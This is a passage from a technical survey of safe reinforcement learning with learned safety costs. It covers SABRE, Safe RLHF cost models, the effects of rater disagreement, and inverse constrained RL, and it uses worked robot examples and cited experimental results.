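The zero-violation algorithms still allow individual unsafe steps. Bennett and colleagues' SABRE algorithm rules these out with certainty. It needs only yes-or-no labels, which people can give more naturally than numbers, but a single wrong label can break the guarantee.

### How SABRE explores

Suppose a cleaning robot can drive anywhere along a corridor marked from 0 to 10. Vacuuming is safe only up to position 6, because small belongings lie on the floor beyond that. The robot is not given this limit. It starts with a class of candidate safety functions, one for each threshold t, which label vacuuming safe up to t and unsafe beyond. Between episodes, it can ask its owner whether an action would be safe in a state it has already seen.

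After the answers "safe" at 3 and "unsafe" at 9, the consistent functions are those with thresholds of at least 3 and below 9. They all mark vacuuming as safe up to 3, but they disagree between 3 and 9. The robot may drive through this region of disagreement and ask about it later, but it may vacuum only up to 3. Similarly, a robot can stop at the top of a staircase and ask later whether rolling forward would have been safe.

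SABRE repeats this on a larger scale:

1. List the policies that take only actions that every consistent function marks as safe, and add the known safe policy.
2. Among these, train a policy on an artificial reward of 1 for each step in a state where the functions disagree about some action.
3. Run that policy for a batch of episodes, then ask for labels on all the disputed actions in the states it saw.
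4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then go back to step 1 and make a new, longer list.
5. After H rounds, where H is the number of steps in an episode, train on the real reward using the final list.

There are H rounds because each one extends what the robot knows by about one step. After h rounds, it almost always knows the safety of the first h actions of any safe policy.

A simpler robot would pursue the real reward and ask whenever it was unsure. Bennett and colleagues point out that the region of disagreement then need not shrink. They prove that the reward lost to remaining disagreement is at most H, the number of steps in an episode, times the highest probability that a safe policy enters the region during an episode. For example, if an episode has five steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and that probability is 1%, the loss is at most 0.05.

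The number of labels grows in proportion to

A H² d_Π d_θ² d_VC log(1/ε) log(1/δ),

ignoring other logarithmic factors. Here A is the number of actions, ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, and δ is the probability of missing that target. The other three factors measure how hard the problem is:

- d_VC, the VC dimension, is the largest number of situations that the class can label in every possible combination. For thresholds it is 1.
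- d_θ, the disagreement coefficient, limits how much functions close to the true one can disagree among themselves. If the robot visits all positions equally often, thresholds that each differ from the true one on at most 1% of visits disagree on at most 2%, so the coefficient is 2.
- d_Π is the number of policies needed to cover everything that any safe policy visits. With finitely many states, it is at most the number of states.

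Each batch of labels at least halves the share of the exploring policy's visits that fall in the region of disagreement, until that share is negligible, so the bound on labels depends on ε only through a logarithm. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100.

In a small proof-of-concept test with five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions over 7,000 episodes and reached near-optimal reward. It queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The environment was designed to fit the theory, so the test is better evidence that the algorithm works under its assumptions than that those assumptions hold in practice.

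### Where the certainty comes from

The safety proof is short. The true safety function is in the class at the start, and exact labels never contradict it, so it always remains among the functions consistent with the labels. If all of these functions mark an action as safe, the true one does too. The proof doesn't depend on chance, so it holds for any set of labels, however small or unlucky. Chance affects only the reward and the number of questions.

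The proof assumes exact labels, realizability and a known safe policy. If a trained classifier supplies the labels and its own rule is in the class, the proof still holds for the learned cost ĉ. It then guarantees that every action is safe under ĉ, but not under the true cost c.

Suppose the owner wrongly answers "safe" at 7. Every consistent function now has a threshold of at least 7, so the robot may vacuum anywhere from 6 to 7. The error is permanent because these functions all label those positions safe, so SABRE never queries the owner about them again.

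A wrong "unsafe" at 3 is less dangerous. All the remaining thresholds are below 3, so the robot cleans less of the corridor than it could. The software can detect the error only if the same batch of questions also included position 5 and the owner correctly answered "safe". No threshold is both below 3 and at least 5, so no consistent function is left. The software has to check for this case because the definition in step 1, taken literally, would allow every policy when no remaining function marks anything as unsafe.

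### What repeated labels repair

If each label is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that even 14 labels are all correct is below one half. Asking several people and taking the majority helps a great deal if their errors are independent. A majority of 11 votes is wrong only if at least six voters are wrong, which has probability

Σ_{k=6}^{11} (11 choose k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(11−k) ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. Over 1,000 queries, the chance of any wrong majority is at most 0.6%, so SABRE's guarantee holds with probability above 99%, at the price of 11,000 votes. More queries add little to the votes needed for each. A million queries would need 19 votes each for the same confidence.

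However, the 5% figure may be too optimistic for SABRE, which queries only disputed cases. As training continues, these cases get closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where people are probably least reliable. If voters are wrong 40% of the time there, the majority of 11 voters is wrong about a quarter of the time, and reducing that to 6 in a million would take several hundred votes per question.

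Collecting more votes on the same situation doesn't correct errors that all labellers share. If nobody can see a ring on a dark rug at position 7, all 11 votes will be "safe". If such blind spots cover 1% of the situations that SABRE queries, 1,000 queries will return about ten wrong majorities, however many people vote. Eleven classifiers trained on the same data may well share mistakes too.

### A safety rule outside the class

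Correct labels do not guarantee safety if the true function is missing from the class. Suppose vacuuming is safe up to position 6 except between 2 and 3, where someone has left a necklace. The owner correctly answers "safe" at 1 and at 5. Every threshold function consistent with these answers labels everything up to 5 as safe, so the robot vacuums up the necklace. More votes would not help, because the answers were already correct, and SABRE does not query position 2.5 because every consistent function labels it safe.

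Engineers could enlarge the class to allow for one unsafe gap of any width. The same two labels would then certify nothing strictly between 1 and 5, because the gap could be anywhere in that range. If the class contains every possible function, the robot can vacuum only at positions labeled "safe". A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but each label certifies less. The guarantee depends on the class containing the true function, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation and leave to future work.

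An experiment in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) illustrates how unsafe an agent can be when it assumes the wrong function class. It used 100 random gridworlds in which a curved link function turned a safety score into the probability of a "safe" label. One agent fitted a linear model to the labels, following an algorithm with a safety proof for linear problems. It took 18.3 unsafe actions on average, only somewhat fewer than the 23.2 taken by an agent that moved at random. An agent that used the right link function but checked only the safety of its current step took 3.3.

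Their own method, LoBiSaRL, took none. It aims to remove another of SABRE's assumptions, that a known safe action exists in every state. In their counterexample, a racing driver doing 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall has no safe action. LoBiSaRL instead assumes a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, which never moves the agent far in one step. Together with smoothness assumptions, this limits how far the safety score can fall by the end of the episode. The agent takes an action only if the score would still be high enough after the largest possible fall.

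LoBiSaRL also allows independent zero-mean noise in the labels, so its safety holds with high probability instead of certainty. If each of 50 steps is safe with probability at least 99.9%, all of them are safe with probability at least 95%. The printed theorem uses the probability of an unsafe step where this calculation requires the probability of a safe one, which is presumably a misprint. The extra caution reduced reward to 76% of what an unconstrained agent received, compared with 86% for the agent that checked only its current step. The method still requires realizability, since it assumes the features and link function are known and correct.

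### Extrapolating from numeric measurements

Numbers carry more information than yes-or-no labels. Suppose the robot can measure a safety margin, which is 6 − x at position x. If it knows the margin is linear, it can calculate from readings of 5 at position 1 and 4 at position 2 that the threshold is at 6. From two "safe" labels at the same positions, it would learn nothing about positions beyond 2.

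A weaker assumption is that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a reading y at position x is off by at most E, the true margin at another position x′ is at least

y − E − L |x′ − x|,

and x′ is safe if this is not negative. With L = 1 and E = 0.5, a reading of 3 at position 3 certifies everything up to 5.5. If engineers assume L = 0.5 when the true slope is 1, the same reading certifies everything up to 8, two units past the real threshold. If they assume L = 5, it certifies only up to 3.5, and the robot has to advance in small steps.

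In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) build an algorithm called LoSBO on this rule and prove with certainty that it never tries an unsafe point. Their proof does not require the errors to average zero, so it covers a learned margin with a persistent bias, provided that the bias never exceeds E at the points the algorithm measures. This is unusual among guarantees for learned costs. The proof does require a worst-case bound on the error, which a blind spot can violate, and a bound on the slope of the true margin, which may not exist for a hazard with a sharp edge, such as a staircase.

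Most methods of this kind are based on SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to noisy readings. It tries only points that are safe at the pessimistic end of the model's uncertainty interval. The interval's width depends on a user-supplied upper bound on the unknown function's norm, a rough measure of how sharply the function can vary. Fiedler and colleagues tested different bounds on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10. They tested each bound 10,000 times per function, with a target failure rate of at most 1%.

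| Safety rule | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, common rule of thumb | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
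| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The guarantee is meant to hold for each function, but with an assumed norm of 2.5, the violation rate on the worst function was 13 times the target. The average rate was just below the target, so an engineer who tested many functions and checked only the average would miss the failure. Setting the norm bound too high is safe but often prevents any exploration. LoSBO did best, but the experimenters calculated its slope bound from the true function and added 10%, so the test does not show what happens when that bound is wrong.

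A slope bound at least has a physical meaning. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that typical engineering knowledge does not currently yield an upper bound on the norm, and that algorithms that need one cannot be made safe in practice. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. PACSBO still assumes that the true function belongs to the space in which the norm is defined, which is a form of realizability. The newer reinforcement learning methods of Wendl and colleagues and of Vignola and colleagues also need a known norm bound for the environment's dynamics.

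### Results that relax realizability

One way to relax the assumption is to stop discarding functions for contradicting a single label. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, keep every function whose error on the labels is close to the lowest in the class, and classify a case only when all of these functions agree. With high probability, the answers then match those of the best function in the class. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) explains that this works even with noisy labels.

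One wrong "safe" label at 7 therefore no longer rules out the true threshold, but the method certifies less. With 10,000 labels at random positions in the corridor, 5% random errors and 95% confidence, an earlier version keeps every function whose error is within about 23 percentage points of the lowest, and so certifies vacuuming only up to about 3.5. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's version reduces this tolerance to about 5 points and certifies vacuuming up to about 5.4. Exact labels at the same positions would leave only a gap of about 0.002 around the threshold undecided.

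Matching the best function in the class is much weaker than being safe. In the corridor with the necklace, the best threshold is still 6, so the method eventually certifies vacuuming between 2 and 3 as safe. The best function is also defined on the distribution of the labelled data, and training can move the policy away from that distribution.

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of unsafe trials without assuming anything about the safety function. The user chooses the permitted share. The algorithm keeps a running score that rises after an unsafe trial and falls a little after a safe one. A higher score makes the next choice more cautious, and once the score reaches 1, the algorithm uses only points it already knows to be safe. With a permitted share of 10%, at most 10 of 100 trials are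 unsafe.

This result requires exact feedback on the safety of every trial. A version for noisy feedback holds with high probability if there is a known bound on how often large errors occur. Violations that a learned cost misses never raise the score, so all 100 trials could be unsafe while the recorded violation rate stays at zero.

Another approach replaces safety labels with a mentor who shows the agent what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without further assumptions, an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, avoid this by assuming that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in similar states, with a loss of at most L times the distance between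 the states. The agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action in a nearby state. Otherwise it asks and copies the answer. The algorithm doesn't use L, so nobody has to guess it, but a larger L weakens the bound.

Over T steps in an n-dimensional state space, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor is of order L × T^(−1/(2n+2)), and it asks on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions, ignoring logarithms and other factors. With one dimension, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps, and halving the extra risk takes 16 times as many steps. With ten dimensions, it asks more than 500,000 questions in a million steps, and halving the extra risk takes about four million times as many steps.

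This proof still assumes realizability, but for the mentor's policy, which must belong to a class the agent can learn. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would vacuum up the necklace, the agent may do the same.

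## What human judgments and demonstrations can reveal about a cost

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't settle every question about a cost. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Checking a constraint requires knowing how a policy's expected cost compares with the limit, and human comparisons, safety labels and expert demonstrations often don't identify this, even when every answer is honest and careful.

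### Comparisons leave the limit open

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to put a number on either. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In this model, a rater picks answer A as more harmful than answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(c(A) − c(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The curve σ, called the link function, maps a cost difference of 0 to a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 to 73% and a difference of 3 to 95%. If the model is right, unlimited comparisons determine these probabilities, and inverting σ recovers the cost differences.

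Under the Bradley–Terry model, pairwise comparisons reveal only differences in cost. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted choice probabilities, and that the scores share a common scale only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Raters of language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects one prompt with another. Each prompt x then has its own free constant k(x), because the costs c(x, y) and c(x, y) + k(x) predict the same choices between answers y. Training a neural network will set these constants by generalising from similar text, but *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the network's scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

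These constants are harmless in ordinary RLHF. The policy does not choose its prompts, so they add the same amount to every policy's average cost and do not change which policy is best under a fixed penalty. However, they can change which policies meet a cost limit. If the constants average 3, every policy's expected cost rises by 3, and a limit of 0 that many policies met before may exclude all of them.

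Human judgments also don't determine the scale of a cost. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which studies learned rewards, doubling both the reward weights and the randomness of people's choices leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A large difference in harm judged by careless raters therefore looks the same as a small difference judged by careful ones. If the cost limit is zero, a single wrong scale does not matter, because it multiplies both sides of the constraint. But if raters are careful about medical advice and careless about insults, the medical answers will weigh too heavily in the average.

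*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) goes further and allows for defaults, which are leanings that affect a choice whatever the content, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. The log-odds of a choice are then

attention × (difference in score) + default.

Suppose raters pick A as more harmful 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. With full attention, A may be worse by 1 with no default, the two may be equally harmful with a default of 1 toward A, or B may be worse by 1 with a default of 2 toward A. For any set of scores, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly, so a larger model or more comparisons cannot determine which scores are right. If there are no defaults but attention varies from pair to pair, the data show which answer in each pair is worse, but not by how much.

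### How Safe RLHF fixes the zero point

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, add a second kind of question. Raters first label each answer safe or unsafe, and "safe" means that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asked how to become a serial killer, a model might give a detailed answer, which wins on helpfulness, or refuse, which wins on harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which minimises, for each pair,

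−log σ(ĉ(worse) − ĉ(better)) − log σ(s₁ ĉ(worse)) − log σ(s₂ ĉ(better)),

where s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer that the rater labelled unsafe and −1 for a safe one.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry model again. The other two treat each label as another comparison, between the answer and an imaginary answer on the boundary, where the cost is zero. Because every answer to every prompt is compared with this same boundary, the free constants disappear. The learned cost is then the log-odds that a rater will label the answer unsafe, so a cost of 0 means a 50% chance and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

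Dai and colleagues first state their goal as ĉ ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, they instead require the expected learned cost plus an adjustable margin to be at most zero. They then train the policy with a primal-dual loop. Human raters found a 7-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from this formulation and lists successors that change the constraint, including one that compares distributions of cost instead of expected cost.

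Average log-odds are an odd quantity to limit because log-odds have no lower bound, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. A count of bumps cannot fall below zero, so a limit on average bumps does restrict how often bad shifts occur. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts, where one answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy is feasible, although a rater would label the second answer unsafe with a probability above 99%. With these two scores, a policy could give unsafe answers two-thirds of the time and still meet the limit.

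The same thing happened in their training runs, which started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its answers had a positive cost. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. Peng and colleagues therefore penalise the average of max(ĉ, 0), which no negative cost can offset. That average is zero only if every answer has ĉ ≤ 0, which restores the original goal of Dai and colleagues. With this penalty, the number of unsafe answers fell. However, a missed violation has a negative learned cost, so it adds nothing to this penalty.

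### Right order, right labels, wrong average

A cost model that ranks every pair correctly and gets every safety label right can still have the wrong average, because stretching or squeezing the scores on either side of zero changes neither the order nor the labels.

The hospital robot is limited to an average of two bumps per shift. A policy that causes one bump in nine shifts out of ten and 21 in the tenth averages three, so it breaks the limit. Subtracting the limit from each shift's count gives true scores of −1 for the ordinary shifts and +19 for the bad one, with an average of +1. A learned cost that assigns −1 and +3 instead ranks the shifts in the same order and correctly labels each as under or over the limit, but its average is −0.6, so the policy passes.

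If raters chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the frequency of their mistakes would show how much two shifts differ in cost, and a method that knows the link function could invert it during training. Raters who never make mistakes provide only an order and a boundary. Consistent answers can therefore contain less information about the size of a harm than inconsistent ones.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that learned costs tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. One accident often leads to more, since a robot that has just hit something is likely to be near other hazards. Total costs therefore have a heavy right tail, with a few episodes far worse than the rest. A Bradley–Terry model learns a more symmetric distribution of costs, which makes the average too low. The training loss helps explain this.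 It pushes up an unsafe episode's total learned cost, Ĉ, with a gradient of size σ(−Ĉ). This is 0.5 at Ĉ = 0 but less than 0.01 at Ĉ = 5, so training soon stops separating bad episodes from terrible ones.

Their remedy is a dead zone of width δ above the limit. For an unsafe episode, the loss −log σ(Ĉ) becomes −log σ(Ĉ − δ), which keeps pushing the predicted cost up until it is well above δ. With δ = 1, the size of the gradient at Ĉ = 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Another term rewards variety in the learned costs to give the policy a clearer training signal. The cost model first learns from 18,000 queries about old episodes, then from 2,000 about episodes from the policy being trained. During the second stage, the algorithm also adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe episodes closer to the labelled share.

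Li, Ruan and Geng tested the method on simulated robots, with five random seeds per task. A script generated error-free labels from the true cost. The table gives the average true cost in three navigation tasks and the accuracy of each cost model.

| Task | Limit | Policy trained on true cost | Policy with standard loss | Policy with dead zone | Accuracy, standard loss | Accuracy, dead zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
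| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 85% | 87% |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 84% | 86% |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 82% | 80% |

With the standard loss, the average learned cost ended close to its limit of zero in all three tasks, but the true cost ended 20% to 35% over the true limit. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because in the Button task the standard cost model was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone model, and its policy still exceeded the limit by 27%. The gap was smaller in three running tasks with a limit of 5, where costs were between 4.9 and 5.9 with the standard loss and between 4.6 and 4.9 with the dead zone.

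The dead zone did not achieve this alone, since without the second stage of labels its policies averaged 22.7 in the Goal task and 37.5 in the Push task, both over the limit. The experiments that favoured starting at δ = 1 compared each setting with the true costs, which engineers would not have. In a smaller test on a one-billion-parameter language model, an AI judge gave the new method a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF. That test had no true cost, so it could not check whether the constraint was met.

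### What the dead-zone theorems establish

The main theorem covers a simplified case in which training adjusts the learned cost of each episode separately. If training starts from the same value and uses the same ordinary learning rate for both losses, an unsafe episode always has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. The theorem does not relate either learned cost to the true cost.

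The same update rule also limits how much the dead zone can raise the learned cost. Subtracting δ from the dead-zone cost turns its updates into standard updates from a starting point δ lower. Since the standard update preserves order, this shifted cost stays below the standard cost, and the gap between the dead-zone and standard costs never reaches δ. In the robot example, where one shift in ten is unsafe, a dead zone of 1 therefore raises the average by less than 0.1. The learned average rises from −0.6 but stays below −0.5, and a policy with three bumps per shift still passes.

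Li, Ruan and Geng prove that high learned costs become more likely, which they describe as a heavier right tail. Adding a fixed amount to the learned cost of every unsafe episode would do the same, so the proof does not show that the learned distribution takes the shape of the true one. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is, because a real cost model is a network that uses the same weights for all episodes and trains on several loss terms at once.

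A separate theorem states that the full algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, assuming, among other things, that the cost model settles much faster than the policy changes. The constraint in this theorem is the learned one, and the proof does not connect it to the true cost. Li, Ruan and Geng also list the need for error-free feedback as a limitation.

### Blame for single steps

A label on a whole segment does not show which step was unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that every step is either safe (0) or unsafe (1) and that engineers know the cost limit. A rater watches an episode, then labels each segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step.

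The probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. For 200 steps that are each 95% likely to be safe, this product is about 0.00004, and such small values make training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give each step its segment's label and train an ordinary classifier. This labels every unsafe step correctly, but a safe step is mislabeled whenever its segment also contains an unsafe step. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for each step is the fraction of its appearances that were in safe segments, and it marks the step unsafe if that fraction is below one half.

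All the errors are then false alarms, so the learned total is never below the true total, and any policy that meets the limit under ĉ also meets it under c. Few results about learned costs establish anything about the true cost, and this one requires two strong assumptions. One is that the labels are correct. This can be relaxed somewhat, because if raters independently miss an unsafe step in fewer than half of the segments that contain it, its fraction still falls below one half with unlimited data. But the guarantee fails if the raters share a blind spot, for example if none of them can see bumps in the dim corridor and every segment there looks safe.

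The other assumption is that the feedback includes every state and action. A policy keeps reaching new states during training, so Chirra and colleagues send an episode to the rater whenever it contains enough states that no rater has seen. Their software decides which states are new by grouping similar ones, so a new hazard that resembles a familiar state could go unrated.

False alarms also reduce reward. If a harmless doorway appears mostly in segments that end in a bump, the classifier marks the doorway unsafe. Only single-step segments are certain to prevent this. Chirra and colleagues report results close to those of an agent that knows the cost, but in tests by Li, Ruan and Geng, the same method earned a reward of 5.8 in the Goal task, compared with 23.4 with the dead zone. Its true cost was 8.2, far below the limit of 20, while its learned cost was about 90.

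*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) drops the assumption that engineers know the limit. Its labels record only whether an episode's total cost was too high. One of its models estimates the cost of each step and the limit together. Adding 5 to the limit and spreading 5 more units of cost over the steps leaves the model's predictions unchanged. This shift doesn't affect the constraint, since both sides move together, but it means the estimates are not amounts of harm.

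Low and Kumar's main model estimates, after each step, the probability that the episode is still within the limit. A step's score is the new probability divided by the old one, so a step that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 scores 0.25. The scores multiply to give the final probability. Low and Kumar want this probability to average at least 0.9, and they require the average of its logarithm to be at least log 0.9. This condition is stricter because, by Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

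Their algorithm then discounts later steps, which can undo the protection. With γ = 0.99, a step at time 500 has a weight of about 0.007. If that step lowers the probability from 1 to 0.01, the discounted sum falls by only 0.03, well within the allowance of 0.105. A policy that does this in every episode would still satisfy the constraint, although each episode is 99% likely to be unsafe.

On 12 simulated tasks with a true limit of 25 and eight seeds each, the main model kept the average cost within the limit every time. The model that estimates both costs and a limit did much worse on some tasks, averaging 284 on one. The method of Chirra and colleagues averaged 33.8 on a driving task, so its guarantee does not fully carry over to neural networks. A script produced error-free labels, as in the dead-zone tests. The method also assumes that costs are never negative, so no later step can make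 an unsafe episode safe.

Low and Kumar found that the blame was highest in the few steps just after the total cost passed 25, and much lower elsewhere. For the hospital robot, the third bump of a shift would get most of the blame and the first two little. The scores therefore depend on the limit and on what has already happened in the episode. If the hospital changed its limit to one bump, it would need new labels.

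### What an average label stands for

We have so far assumed that all the answers reflect a single true cost. Raters often disagree about harm, and when they do, it is less clear what the learned cost estimates.

Suppose each rater labels an answer unsafe when its harm exceeds a personal threshold. The share of "unsafe" labels is then the share of raters whose thresholds are below that harm. The zero point in Safe RLHF becomes the level at which half of this group objects, and hiring a different group moves it even if the answers stay the same. An "unsafe" share of 60% might mean that everyone is unsure, or that three people in five are certain of harm and the other two are certain there is none. Comparisons have the same problem. If half the raters find A worse by 3 and the other half find B worse by 3, the overall split is even, and a Bradley–Terry model rates the two as equally harmful.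 One can instead fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, one for each kind of rater, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* notes that such mixtures are harder to identify.

Raters can disagree widely about safety. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes 31,980 ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts, by raters from 30 demographic groups. The agreement score was 0.24, where 1 would mean full agreement. The wording of the question also affects the ratings. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters scored images as less harmful to themselves than to others. Latinx raters, for example, gave an average score of 0.81 for harm to themselves and 1.20 for harm to others.

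Much of the disagreement among raters seems to be more than carelessness. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected judgments on 150 prompts and found that explaining them required both the prompt's features and the rater's traits. Safety models predicted the judgments better after adapting to individual raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a rater's moral values and individual habits predict safety labels better than demographic group does, although data on values and habits is more expensive to collect.

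Majority voting corrects independent errors well, but it also suppresses minority views. If 30% of people would call an answer unsafe, a majority of three random raters does so 22% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 8% of the time. Adding raters helps if the 30% are mistaken, but if they are the people the answer would hurt, it makes the violation more likely to go unrecorded. Small panels cannot show which is the case. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could reflect a real difference in thresholds or one person's misreading.

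*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data labelling, describes a shift towards keeping the whole distribution of labels instead of a single verdict. A constraint could then require, for example, that no more than one rater in ten would object to an answer. Someone still has to choose that threshold, because it cannot be derived from the labels. Correcting for rater error in a final test also requires someone to decide first which labels are errors.

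### Costs that explain an expert

Demonstrations don't need labels. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, engineers know the reward, watch an expert earn it, and infer the constraint from the rewards that the expert passes up. For example, if hospital porters always take the slow route through the wards when a service corridor would be faster, engineers would infer that some constraint keeps the porters out of the corridor.

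Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy would be optimal under it. Many cost functions pass this test, so they aim to recover the whole set of them instead of a single one. They assume either that the expert may incur no cost at all or that the expert never acts at random. What the set requires of an action depends on the expert's behaviour:

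- If the expert takes the action, its expected future cost equals the expert's own from that state.
- If the expert avoids an action that would earn more reward, that action must have a higher expected future cost.
- If the expert avoids an action that would earn no more reward, the demonstrations give no reason to call it unsafe. Yue and colleagues look for the smallest constraint that explains the expert, so they add no extra cost.

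The set is large partly because the size of the cost is open. When no cost is allowed, the feasible costs of a forbidden action have the form

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) × (extra reward from the action),

where ζ can be any positive number that keeps c(s, a) at or below the largest permitted cost. A porter who avoids the corridor shows that it is off limits, but not whether it causes one bump or a hundred. This is enough to copy a ban. It is not enough to allow the robot two bumps per shift.

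The last case in the list matters more for safety. Porters never take a trolley down the stairs to the boiler room, because there is nothing to deliver there. They would behave the same way whether the stairs were safe or deadly, so no number of recordings of this job can show which is true. The smallest constraint that explains their behaviour leaves the stairs out. If the stairs are dangerous and the robot later gets a job that rewards trips to the boiler room, the learned constraint will miss the violation.

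When some cost is allowed, the set also includes costs with V(s) − γE[V(s′)] added to each step, where s′ is the next state and V is the expert's expected future cost from each state. These terms cancel along any policy's path, except for V at the start, so the total changes by the same amount for all policies. The cancellation depends on how the environment moves from s to s′, so in another environment, or with another robot, the terms no longer cancel and the learned cost may rank policies differently.

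Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the opposite problem of inferring the reward when the constraints are known. They prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics and constraints only if the demonstrations identify it up to a single constant.

### Constraints that mark the point of no return

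Even perfect demonstrations of a strict ban do not reveal what the expert was trying to avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, the states where a failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains the states from which a failure is unavoidable. Suppose a car drives straight at a long wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so when it is 8 metres from the wall it has hit nothing but is already in the tube.

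The demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set from the tube. Any policy that enters the tube later fails, so a policy that never fails must stay out of the tube. The tube also contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube never fails. An expert who avoids the failure set therefore has the same best policies as an expert who avoids the tube.

Qadri and colleagues then prove that the usual learning method returns the tube. The method trains one policy with no constraint, and then trains a classifier to tell that policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

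log( visits by the unconstrained policy / visits by the expert ).

The proof assumes that both policies act with some randomness, so that the unconstrained policy visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube. The score is then infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. Real experts do not visit every safe state, so the learned constraint will also mark the ones they skip as unsafe. Demonstrations of many tasks reduce this problem.

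Qadri and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated car with a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car. The agile version could change its speed and direction about twice as fast as the other. For both versions, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a standard solver computed, with errors where demonstrations were sparse. The agile car's tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. They suggest this is why the effect had gone unnoticed, since earlier studies mostly used agile systems.

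The learned constraint thus depends on both the wall's position and the brakes of the expert's car. If the expert's car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and the constraint forbids anything closer at that speed. A car with better brakes could stop in less distance but would still have to stay 20 metres away. In a narrow street there might be no permitted route for it, so the constrained problem would have no feasible policy.

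Transfer in the other direction, from an agile system to a clumsy one, is safe only if the clumsy system plans ahead with its own dynamics to avoid ever entering the forbidden states. Under that assumption, Qadri and colleagues show that the clumsy system loses nothing by using a constraint from a very agile one, because that constraint is close to the failure set itself. A filter that checks only the present state does not give this protection. With a constraint learned from the car that stops in 10 metres, the filter would let the car that needs 20 metres get within 15 metres of the wall at full speed.

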